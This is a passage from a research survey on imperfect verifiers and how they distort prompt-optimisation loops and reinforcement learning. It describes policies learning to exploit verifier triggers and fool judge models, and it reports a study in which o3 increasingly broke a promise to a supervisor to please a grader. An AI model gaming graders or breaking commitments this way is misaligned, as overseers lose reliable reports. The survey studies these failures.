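The last two shortfalls could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. The Bayesian threshold did help with single decisions on fresh tasks. The average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayesian threshold did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted 8% of changes instead of 44%. One explanation for the difference is that lock-in already makes a greedy loop strict, so extra strictness mostly blocks real gains.

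Shawn considers PACE a sensible default when the evaluation is noisy, while Hu and Tang don't recommend the rules they tested as a general remedy. They differ partly over what counts as success. Shawn mainly counts false acceptances, and reducing those doesn't necessarily produce a better final prompt. In the experiment with the harmful instruction, greedy acceptance and PACE both raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 57 points. When Shawn reduced the available gain, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14.

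The experiments also suit different rules. A strict test is ideal when one change is a large improvement and the rest are useless. The improvements on TREC were a series of moderate ones, which 16 tasks can rarely confirm. In three of Hu and Tang's exploratory runs on TREC, a similar betting test accepted nothing with 16 tasks, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 tasks, the betting test gained 16.0 points and greedy acceptance gained 17.8.

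Lock-in may explain another part of the disagreement. Shawn's greedy loops accepted far more useless changes than the 6.5 expected from even 1,000 proposals when scores stay fixed. The incumbent probably produced new random answers each round, so a lucky score didn't last. A strict rule should help more in that case, because lock-in isn't limiting how many useless changes the loop accepts.

PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so 99 useless proposals could still produce about five false acceptances, at least as many as a greedy loop with fixed scores would make. In Shawn's experiments, PACE made far fewer. The guarantee no longer holds if the loop first picks the best of several candidates on the same tasks.

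The amount of harm false acceptances do is also uncertain. Greedy acceptance lowered the accuracy of Shawn's smallest model by 4.9 points, but the larger models showed no clear loss. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss on Banking77 in their exploratory runs, but it almost disappeared in their pre-registered runs.

### Prompt optimisers and better starting points

The overstatement doesn't depend on the older models and poor starting instructions used in the loops described so far. Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction that an earlier loop had already improved.

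They also tested two widely used prompt optimisers, with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and a larger model writing the instructions. GEPA builds a pool of prompts by reflecting on failures, then returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions and uses the scores so far to decide which to try next. Both started from one-sentence instructions and used the validation set for selection.

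| System and task | Reported gain, 16 tasks | Real gain, 16 tasks | Reported gain, 256 tasks | Real gain, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
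| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 tasks, every system reported much more than it had gained. (GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so the table doesn't cast doubt on them.)

GEPA's real gains were no larger with 256 tasks than with the smaller set. All its runs in the table were limited to 1,000 evaluations, and the smaller set used fewer of them to score each prompt, so GEPA could make about ten times as many attempts at a better one. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions with either set, so it had less to gain from saving evaluations, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain. A small, noisy selection set can therefore be reasonable to search with, even though its scores are a bad measure of the result.

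### Audit sets

The simplest way to measure a loop's gain is to score the starting and final versions on an audit set, a held-out set used for nothing else. Hu and Tang tested this on loops with 16 selection tasks. The gains the loops reported were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. Scoring both versions on 64 fresh tasks removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop uses to score its candidates.

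An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points in these runs. Doubling the audit set to 128 tasks reduces the error to 4.4 points, and measuring a gain of a few points takes several hundred tasks. The audit also stays unbiased only while nobody uses it to choose between versions, because that would make it another selection set.

Correcting the loop's own scores requires nothing extra but works less well. Shrinking each winner's lead by the estimated *h*² removed most of the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. The correction can't remove the luck that builds up in the incumbent, because that luck affects the measured gains of all the candidates together.

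Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose SIREN, a method for evaluating the shortlist of prompts that a search produces. SIREN takes tasks that weren't used in the search and splits them at random into two halves. It uses scores on one half to set a weight for each prompt, then calculates the weighted average accuracy on the other half. It averages the result over ten splits and calculates a confidence interval. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough tasks and a smooth weighting rule, the interval is valid for the performance of that rule on that shortlist. The guarantee doesn't cover a repeat of the search or the single prompt that someone eventually deploys.

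They tested eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. Reporting the best prompt's score gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method, and sometimes reversed the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. But most of that gap probably isn't the winner's curse. The reference weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally (prompts scoring 40% and 30% would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%), so it is close to the shortlist's average rather than its best. A better comparison is to pick the best prompt on one half of the tasks and score it on the other. By that measure, the best prompt's score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points too high.

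### Running the loop on a model that doesn't change

Some claims of self-improvement concern which problems a model can solve rather than its average score, and these can be wrong even on held-out tasks. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B trained on its own solutions with a frozen copy given the same evaluation. One common measure counts a problem as newly solvable if the original model failed all 128 attempts and the trained model solved it at least once in 128. By that measure, the frozen copy gained 7 of 25 problems (28%) without any training.

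Requiring two successes instead of one removed all seven, but it did not fix the measure. Across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, new abilities still appeared 5.8% of the time under the stricter version, slightly more than the 4.8% for one of the self-trained models. Controls therefore need to be repeated as much as experiments do.

Xu and colleagues replaced the threshold with a statistical test for each problem, based on 1,408 attempts by the untrained model. They applied it to 22 competition problems that this model solved at most five times. Training the model on a stronger model's solutions improved its results on 8 to 11 of these problems, while training it on its own solutions improved its results on none to two. The self-training was short, so longer self-training might achieve more.

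The same comparison showed losses that were not visible in the average. One self-training method raised accuracy by 5.6 points on a set of 1,163 borderline problems, but the model stopped reliably solving 106 that it had solved before, compared with a typical loss of eight for the frozen copy.

### What the same budget could have bought

Even a real gain may not justify the search, because repeated attempts at the task might achieve more for the same money. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made this comparison for agent harnesses (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model). They gave each method five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks for coding agents.

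When each method could use the tasks' own tests to pick a successful attempt, five tries with the original harness solved 82.0% of the tasks, averaged over three models. Five tries with a harness that changed between rounds solved 79.0%. Without access to the tests, five tries with the original harness solved 72.3%, and the changing harness solved 67.4%, slightly less than the original solved in a single try. The changes also didn't raise the average score on new tasks. After evolving on 45 tasks, the harness solved 63.2% of 34 others, the same as before it evolved. But each task in that test is worth 2.9 points, so the researchers could easily have missed a small improvement.

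The results were very different on long games with unfamiliar rules. On ARC-AGI-3, an agent that revised only its play averaged 43.3 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.1 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Letting it also revise its harness during a game raised those averages to 77.5 and 38.2. On a second set of games, the improvement was about 11%.

These findings are compatible because the games required no transfer. The agent adapted its harness to one game, and the goal was a high score in that same game. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the games left more room for improvement and gave more detailed feedback. The TREC results above show that some gains carry over to new tasks, at least when the starting prompt is a single sentence.

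### Steering and certifying

Automated research agents also run keep-if-better loops on experiments, often using one score both to guide the search and to support the final claim. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating these two uses. The proposal is modeled on fuzz testing, which finds software bugs by running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. Very few inputs cause a crash, so the fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches and concentrates on inputs that reach new parts. This record guides the search, but only a crash or a similar violation counts as a bug.

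A research agent would likewise need a cheap signal of progress, such as whether an experiment ruled out an explanation. That signal would determine the next experiment, and a hidden test, a replication or a physical experiment would decide whether the result counts as a discovery. The proposal makes three predictions that somebody could test:

1. A good progress signal predicts which results will pass the protected test.
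2. Following it produces more confirmed discoveries for the same cost than repeated sampling.
3. Reporting only results that pass the protected test leads to fewer false discoveries than reporting the steering score.

The third prediction has the most support, since Hu and Tang's loops repeatedly showed gains that disappeared on held-out tasks. The paper itself cites an analysis of MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Agents submit the solution with the best validation score, but submitting the one with the best hidden test score would have raised their medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. This difference somewhat overstates the problem, because the best of many hidden scores is also partly due to luck.

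For the second prediction, the paper gives one example from a simulated world with hidden physical laws. An agent ran once as usual and once with two extra readings, which showed how badly its current law fitted its data and which conditions it had explored. Without the readings, its error stayed above 20 times the noise, and its explanation scored 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.75. With them, it noticed the poor fit in the fourth round, tested whether the hidden particles came in different types, and finally scored 1.0. A single pair of runs could differ by luck, and He and colleagues present it only as proof that such an improvement is possible.

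The protection also weakens with repeated use. Even a result of only pass or fail helps the agent's search if it can keep submitting. A test that passes 5% of useless results has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 such results.

A protected test still has to measure the right thing. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes an agent that was improving the wildfire part of a global ecosystem model. The model predicted too much fire in regions that rarely burn, so the agent added a term that lowered its predictions. An aggressive version of this term got the best global score, 0.6774, compared with 0.6767 for a gentler version. But the aggressive version also suppressed fire in boreal forests, which do burn, and lowered the model's score for that region by 0.086, compared with 0.004 for the gentler one.

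A separate program monitored the agent and sent the agent's results, broken down by region, to a judge model, which rejected the version with the higher global score. The judge and the agent were both GPT-5.5, so the judge was not a more capable model. Srinivasan and Paragiri attribute the better decision to having a judge that hadn't produced the candidates and had to examine the regional results. They describe this as one clear case rather than an average effect, so it doesn't show how often such a judge would help.

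The 0.0007 difference between the global scores could easily be noise, but the damage to the boreal predictions is far too large to be noise. A bigger selection set would not have revealed that damage, and neither would a hidden test that reported only the global average. The certifying test has to report each region separately, and somebody has to decide beforehand how much worse any region may get.

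## Reinforcement learning from verdicts that are sometimes wrong

Reinforcement learning uses verdicts to change the model itself, not just to choose between finished versions of a prompt or a program as a keep-if-better loop does. The model can therefore learn a verifier's mistakes. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic verifier determines the reward, for example by comparing a final answer with an answer key or running a program against unit tests. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 popularised the method in 2025, and most open reasoning models now depend on it.

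The usual algorithm is GRPO, which the forecasting experiments also used. One training step works like this:

1. The policy (the model in training) writes several answers to one question, say eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The result is the answer's advantage. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so those two have an advantage of 0.75 and the other six have −0.25.
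4. The algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the step that caused overconfidence in the forecasting experiments. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips this step. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

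### How random errors shrink the signal

Suppose a share *g* of the answers are good and the verifier's errors are random. On average, a good answer earns a reward equal to the true-positive rate (TPR) and a bad one earns the false-positive rate (FPR). The group's average is therefore *g* × TPR + (1 − *g*) × FPR. Subtracting it gives

average advantage of a good answer = (1 − *g*) × (TPR − FPR) = (1 − *g*) × *J*

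average advantage of a bad answer = −*g* × (TPR − FPR) = −*g* × *J*.

With a perfect verifier, the advantage is 1 − *g* for good answers and −*g* for bad ones, where *g* is the fraction of answers that are good. Random errors multiply this learning signal by *J*, the Youden index. For example, a verifier with 10% false positives and 30% false negatives has a *J* of 0.6. If half the answers are good, the average reward is 0.7 for good answers, 0.1 for bad ones and 0.4 overall. The advantages are therefore +0.3 and −0.3, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 for a perfect verifier.

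The same arithmetic applies when the reward is a single real-world outcome, because luck can make a verdict wrong. In the earlier example, judging a doctor's choice of drug by whether one patient recovered had a *J* of 0.1, so a policy trained on such verdicts would get a tenth of the signal that error-free verdicts would give.

The result is exact for Dr. GRPO. For standard GRPO, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the factor is *J* × σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards under a perfect verifier and σ̃ is the standard deviation with errors. When half the answers are good, this adjustment makes little difference, and the factor in the example is 0.61. Random errors reduce the factor most on hard problems, where few answers are good. When only 2% are good, false positives make the rewards much more variable than they would be under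 a perfect verifier, and the factor falls to 0.27.

### Rate or fate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this result to predict the course of training. If *J* is positive, the share of bad answers shrinks towards zero, and noise affects only how quickly this happens. They estimate that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. If *J* is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if *J* is negative, bad answers take over.

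To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random. Each result is the average of five runs, measured on 594 other problems. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of these.

| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
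| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the prediction in every row. The collapse in the last row was surprisingly severe for a *J* so close to zero. One possible reason is that the training software gave a reward of zero to answers that ran too long, which added false negatives and pushed *J* lower.

False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same *J*. GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains this better than the formula for late training that Rad and colleagues connect it to. Their formula predicts the opposite, because its error rate falls faster when there are no false negatives. On a hard problem, a verifier with only false negatives rejects almost everything, so the rewards vary little and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the effect of each pass. With groups of eight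 and a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, the average push towards good answers is about a quarter stronger with false negatives alone than with false positives alone. On problems that the policy solves more than half the time, false negatives should do more harm.

The experiment stopped after two passes through the data, so it can't show whether noisy training would eventually catch up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computing power recovers the lost accuracy, using two smaller Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics. Sampling more answers per question did not recover it, but the paper didn't test much longer training.

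Noise can also change the final result, even in theory, when training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. This KL penalty is common. Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and noise weakens the reward signal, so the model ends up closer to where it started. If the algorithm maximises the average reward minus β times the KL penalty, the odds of a good answer end up e<sup>*J*/β</sup> times their starting value. With β at 0.5, a perfect verifier would take a policy from 20% accuracy to 65%. A verifier with a *J* of 0.6 would take it to 45%, and longer training wouldn't help. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO.

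The size of the loss depends heavily on the model. When El Mansouri and colleagues flipped 40% of bad verdicts and 50% of good ones, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B on school mathematics was 35.0%, compared with 65.7% after clean training. With flips of 30% and 40%, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points on a harder set. (These runs left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. According to Gupta and Joshi, restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.)

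### Noise on groups and on single answers

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared patterns of random error at the same error rate. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and scored it on 90 others by the average share of tests passed. In one condition, they flipped every test result for a whole group of answers at once, and in another they flipped all the results for single answers.

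Gupta and Joshi report that group-level noise lowered scores by less than 2 points when up to 15% of groups were flipped. In an expanded set of runs, scores late in training were within 1 point of the clean runs at up to 20% noise, about 2 points lower at 30%, and much lower at 40% and above. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

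Noise on single answers lowered the final score more than noise on whole groups. The score was 0.884 without noise, 0.883 with 10% of groups flipped, 0.863 with 10% of single answers flipped, and 0.852 with 10% of individual test results flipped. These comparisons rest on only two runs for each single-answer condition. *J* is 0.8 in all three noisy conditions, so *J* alone can't explain the difference.

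Flipping every verdict in a group reverses every advantage in it. If that happens 10% of the time, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the correct one, so the policy still moves in the right direction. A group of eight correct answers still has no effect on the policy after a flip, because all eight fail and their advantages stay at zero. If each verdict flips independently at the same 10% rate, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight correct answers is marked wrong, and the policy then learns to avoid a correct answer. Late in training, most groups consist mainly of correct answers, so such mistakes probably become a large part of the signal.

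Two features of the experiment may have made noise look less harmful. Plesner and colleagues randomly chose which verdicts to flip anew each time a problem came up, so no problem had a permanently wrong verdict. They also penalised answers without a proper code block, and the noise never affected that penalty. Some of the improvement under noise may therefore come from learning to format answers.

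### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The policy can make a bad answer more likely to pass when the verifier's errors are systematic, but not when they are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* added systematic errors to an otherwise perfect verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table gives the accuracy of two models on new sums after training.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
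|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
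| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |

The "python" error had a very low false-positive rate at the start, so *J* was close to 1 even though training later collapsed. The policy learned to write Python code that it couldn't run and then make up the output. Rewarding "Certainly" was less harmful because the policy could start with that word and still do the sum properly. But once every answer passed, the reward no longer pushed the policy to get better at sums.

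Two properties of a trigger largely determined the outcome. One is how often it appears in the policy's answers before training. The other is its conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing it. A positive value means that the trigger tends to appear in better answers. The researchers used 51 three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

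| Phrase that always passes | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first phrase comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The second and third are part of normal working, so they became more common along with correct answers until every answer passed. The last was rare and appeared mostly in worse answers, so correct answers became more common instead, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

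The same flaw can be disastrous for one model and harmless for another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the error had no effect on it. When "python" earned a false pass only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than normal. A verifier that makes the same error every time can therefore be worse for training than one that makes it only some of the time.

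Reducing a verifier's error rate can make the policy less accurate. The researchers halved the band of the verifier that accepted answers close to the truth, so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the truth. The verifier made fewer errors, but the policy's accuracy fell, probably because the policy learned to overshoot or undershoot.

Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer in English. At first, nearly all correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned to do the sums, with a delay. This works only if the policy can find some form of correct answer that passes, so it can't learn a topic if the verifier rejects every answer on it.

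### "Good enough" and "destructive"

In the titles of their 2026 papers, Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier good enough, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive to RLVR. Gupta and Joshi reconcile these claims by pointing out that the two groups studied different errors. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

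With a wrong reference of this kind, the verifier always accepts the same mistake and rejects the right answer, so *J* is negative on that question however good the verifier is elsewhere. The policy also already tends to make this mistake, as can happen when a model's own majority votes supply the reward. Randomly flipped verdicts reward many different wrong answers, so they don't push the policy towards any particular one. That may be why, in another study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when 40% of questions had flipped rewards. It reached 75.9% without noise.

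Some systematic errors do little harm. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky software tests mentioned in the first section raised the reward during training by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2 points. Over 800 steps, the policy didn't learn to produce more of the incorrect programs that passed the tests.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the type of error determines the kind of outcome and the error rate mostly determines its size. Their conclusion fits most of the evidence, but it doesn't give a safe error rate. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although *J* was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning.

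### Gains from random rewards

A coin-flip reward has a *J* of zero, so it shouldn't improve the policy. But in *Spurious Rewards*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models trained on random rewards gained little or got worse.

One of three explanations researchers have proposed is that clipping can favour answers the policy already tends to give. Qwen often solves mathematics problems by writing code, which happens to help, so strengthening that habit would raise accuracy even if the rewards contained no information.

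The second is that the model had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

The third explanation is that stronger models benefit more. Its supporters calculate that clipping is too weak to produce the effect and report gains in models other than Qwen.

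The dispute is unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The contamination result is the most troubling for other research, because many studies of noisy rewards train Qwen models and test them on the same benchmarks. If random rewards can raise a score by 21 points, a similar gain from a noisy verifier is weak evidence that the model learned anything from its verdicts. A control run with random rewards would help show whether the verdicts caused the gain, as would testing on problems written after the model's training data ended.

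### Judges and rubrics as rewards

Outside mathematics and code, the reward often comes from a language model, sometimes with a rubric. These judges tend to accept answers they should reject, and a policy can learn to exploit this. Attacks on judges use text that makes approval more likely without improving the answer. A policy can find such text by itself, like the lone colon in the first section. In one study in the survey, training against a judge that gave only yes-or-no verdicts collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics, and the policy mostly ended up submitting empty answers.

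Plesner and colleagues saw a milder version when they replaced their unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then declined, while the scores the judge assigned kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of the successes, but the smaller one accepted more failures. Each result comes from a single run.

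Rubrics add the problem of missing criteria. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of medical questions in which the policy learned to get a weak judge to mark more criteria as met. Among the criteria newly marked as met, the share marked wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But other judges who compared the answers without a rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, probably because the rubric left out some of what makes an answer good.

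When researchers planted eight biases in rubric judges, the policy learned to exploit six of them. This took between 68 and 478 training steps, and took longer for biases that had less to do with the task. A short trial run could therefore miss a flaw that becomes serious later.

Using a stronger judge doesn't always solve the problem either. In another study, policies exploited judges of every size that didn't reason before answering. Policies trained with judges that did reason also scored well with the separate, more trusted judge that the researchers used to measure real quality. Those policies won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark, partly by fooling its judge.

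### Learning to please the grader

So far, a policy has found flaws in the grader by chance, when a wrong answer happened to pass. A model that can tell it is being graded could look for them deliberately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training makes models aim more for what the grader rewards.

It is hard to measure whether a model is optimizing for the grader's approval or for the user's benefit, because both produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards helpful answers. To create a conflict, the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the two preferences are swapped. If the model mainly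 follows the grader, each copy should favor the behavior that its own grader rewards.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
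|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, while choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. This makes it less likely that the rise occurred simply because later versions absorbed the documents better. The trend was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on two of the other three main sets.

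The method may be biased towards the grader. When Højmark and colleagues tested it on models they had trained to please a known authority, it usually identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks a model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. Changes in the measured lean during training are therefore more trustworthy than its level at any one point.

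Training a model to cheat had a larger effect. On one coding-style preference, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to exploit flawed tests shifted by 86. Kimi K2.5 shifted by 2 points without this training and 15 with it.

This doesn't show that verifier errors caused the change in o3, since the study didn't vary the verifier's accuracy. But it makes one result from the arithmetic experiments less reassuring. Triggers that were rare and unhelpful at the start tended to disappear in those experiments, but a model that reasons about its grader might work out what the grader accepts without first producing it by chance.

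### Remedies and what they were tested on

The algorithm can correct for random errors if their rates are known. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each reward *r* with (*r* − FPR)/*J*. With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, the reward is 1.5 for an accepted answer and −0.17 for a rejected one. The average reward is then 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 ≈ 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, as with a perfect verifier.

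In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group's average cancels the FPR term, so the correction only divides every advantage by *J*. Giving the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty would have the same effect. In standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction entirely, so the method also has to estimate what the standard deviation would be without errors.

The correction usually recovers part of the loss. With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, it raised Qwen3-0.6B from 65.9% to 70.6% on school mathematics, compared with 74.3% after clean training. In one case, it beat clean training by 5 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction helps the model generalise, but the reward may also have had too little weight in the clean run.

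In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a method that needs only the false-negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method can estimate this rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects.

The table lists these corrections and some other remedies. The figures for the trusted verifier come from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, those for reward rescaling from El Mansouri and colleagues, and the rest from the survey.

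| Remedy | Kind of error in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale rewards using both error rates | Real reward models | Up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code |
| Correct for false negatives only | Planted rejections of one format | Score rose from 20.4 to 31.2 |
| Correct for false negatives only | Real verifiers | 1.2 to 2.8 points |
| Have a small model recheck rejections | Right answers that a rule rejects | 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step |
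| Retrain the judge on known exploits | Exploitable false positives | False positives per run fell from 655 to 42 on average |
| Use a trusted verifier every tenth step | Planted errors that cause a plateau | Most of the harm disappeared |
| Use a trusted verifier every second step | Planted error that causes collapse | No collapse |

Gradient corrections failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong references, even with the true error rates. Nobody has tested either version against an exploitable false positive, but there is good reason to expect failure there too, because dividing the advantages by *J* strengthens the reward for a false pass as much as the reward for a good answer.

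Estimating the rates also takes labelled data. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of their training questions, about 1,500, and made wrong answers by altering correct ones. A verifier may reject these answers more or less often than it rejects the policy's own mistakes.

Making a verifier more accurate improves the final model less than one might expect. In the survey, one trained verifier was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker but improved the final model by only 0.8 points. Retraining judges on known exploits prevented all eight collapses in the experiments that used this method, but a new search still found exploits that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

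In the arithmetic experiments, the policy usually kept producing the trigger, and the flawed verifier ended up accepting every answer. Its verdicts then had no effect, because the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all pass. All the learning came from the occasional steps that used the trusted verifier. Such checks are therefore useful when running them at every step is impractical. When the trigger caused collapse, however, checking every tenth step only delayed it.

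Repairing the data is sometimes the best remedy. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked against wrong references. In the study of leaky tests, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false passes.

### Why accuracy before training can mislead

A verifier's accuracy before training is measured on the answers the policy gives at that point. Training changes those answers, favouring whatever the verifier accepts. The "python" error, for example, barely showed up in the first measurement but was decisive by the end of training. Judges can also get worse at catching mistakes as the generator improves, as the first section described.

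A judge's accuracy before training is somewhat useful for predicting whether it will improve a policy. In one comparison in the survey, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. But accuracy is a poor guide to smaller differences between judges. A checklist-based judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark but still trained better policies.

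Knowing which verifier was used may not be enough to determine its error rate. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested widely used mathematics checkers by rewriting reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection had to be an error. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. The method needs no human judge, but it finds only the errors that its rewrites cover.

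A safer approach is to measure both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and to track a trusted score alongside the reward. If the reward rises while the trusted score stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the verifier.

The evidence behind most of this advice is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several important results came from a single run. The results of the arithmetic experiments were consistent across three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model, but the errors were artificial and the task was simple. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. In work up to September 2026, the survey found no training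 studies of verifier errors in long tasks where an agent uses tools.

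## Systems that supply their own checks

Reference answers and test suites cost money to write, and much work has none. One shortcut is to let a model grade its own output and then train it on the grades. This can work because judging an answer is often easier than producing it. But whatever misled the model when it wrote an answer may mislead it again when it grades it.

### The generation-verification gap

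Language models can be better at judging answers than at producing them, just as someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may still recognise its name in a list. The size of this difference is called the generation-verification gap, and *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2025) argues that it is the key to self-improvement.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) define the gap for a self-improving model as the share of its own answers that it judges correctly, minus the share that it gets right. Suppose a model writes 100 answers and gets 60 right. If it accepts 54 of the right answers and rejects 28 of the 40 wrong ones, it judges 82 correctly and the gap is 22 points. If it accepted every answer, it would judge 60 correctly and the gap would be zero.

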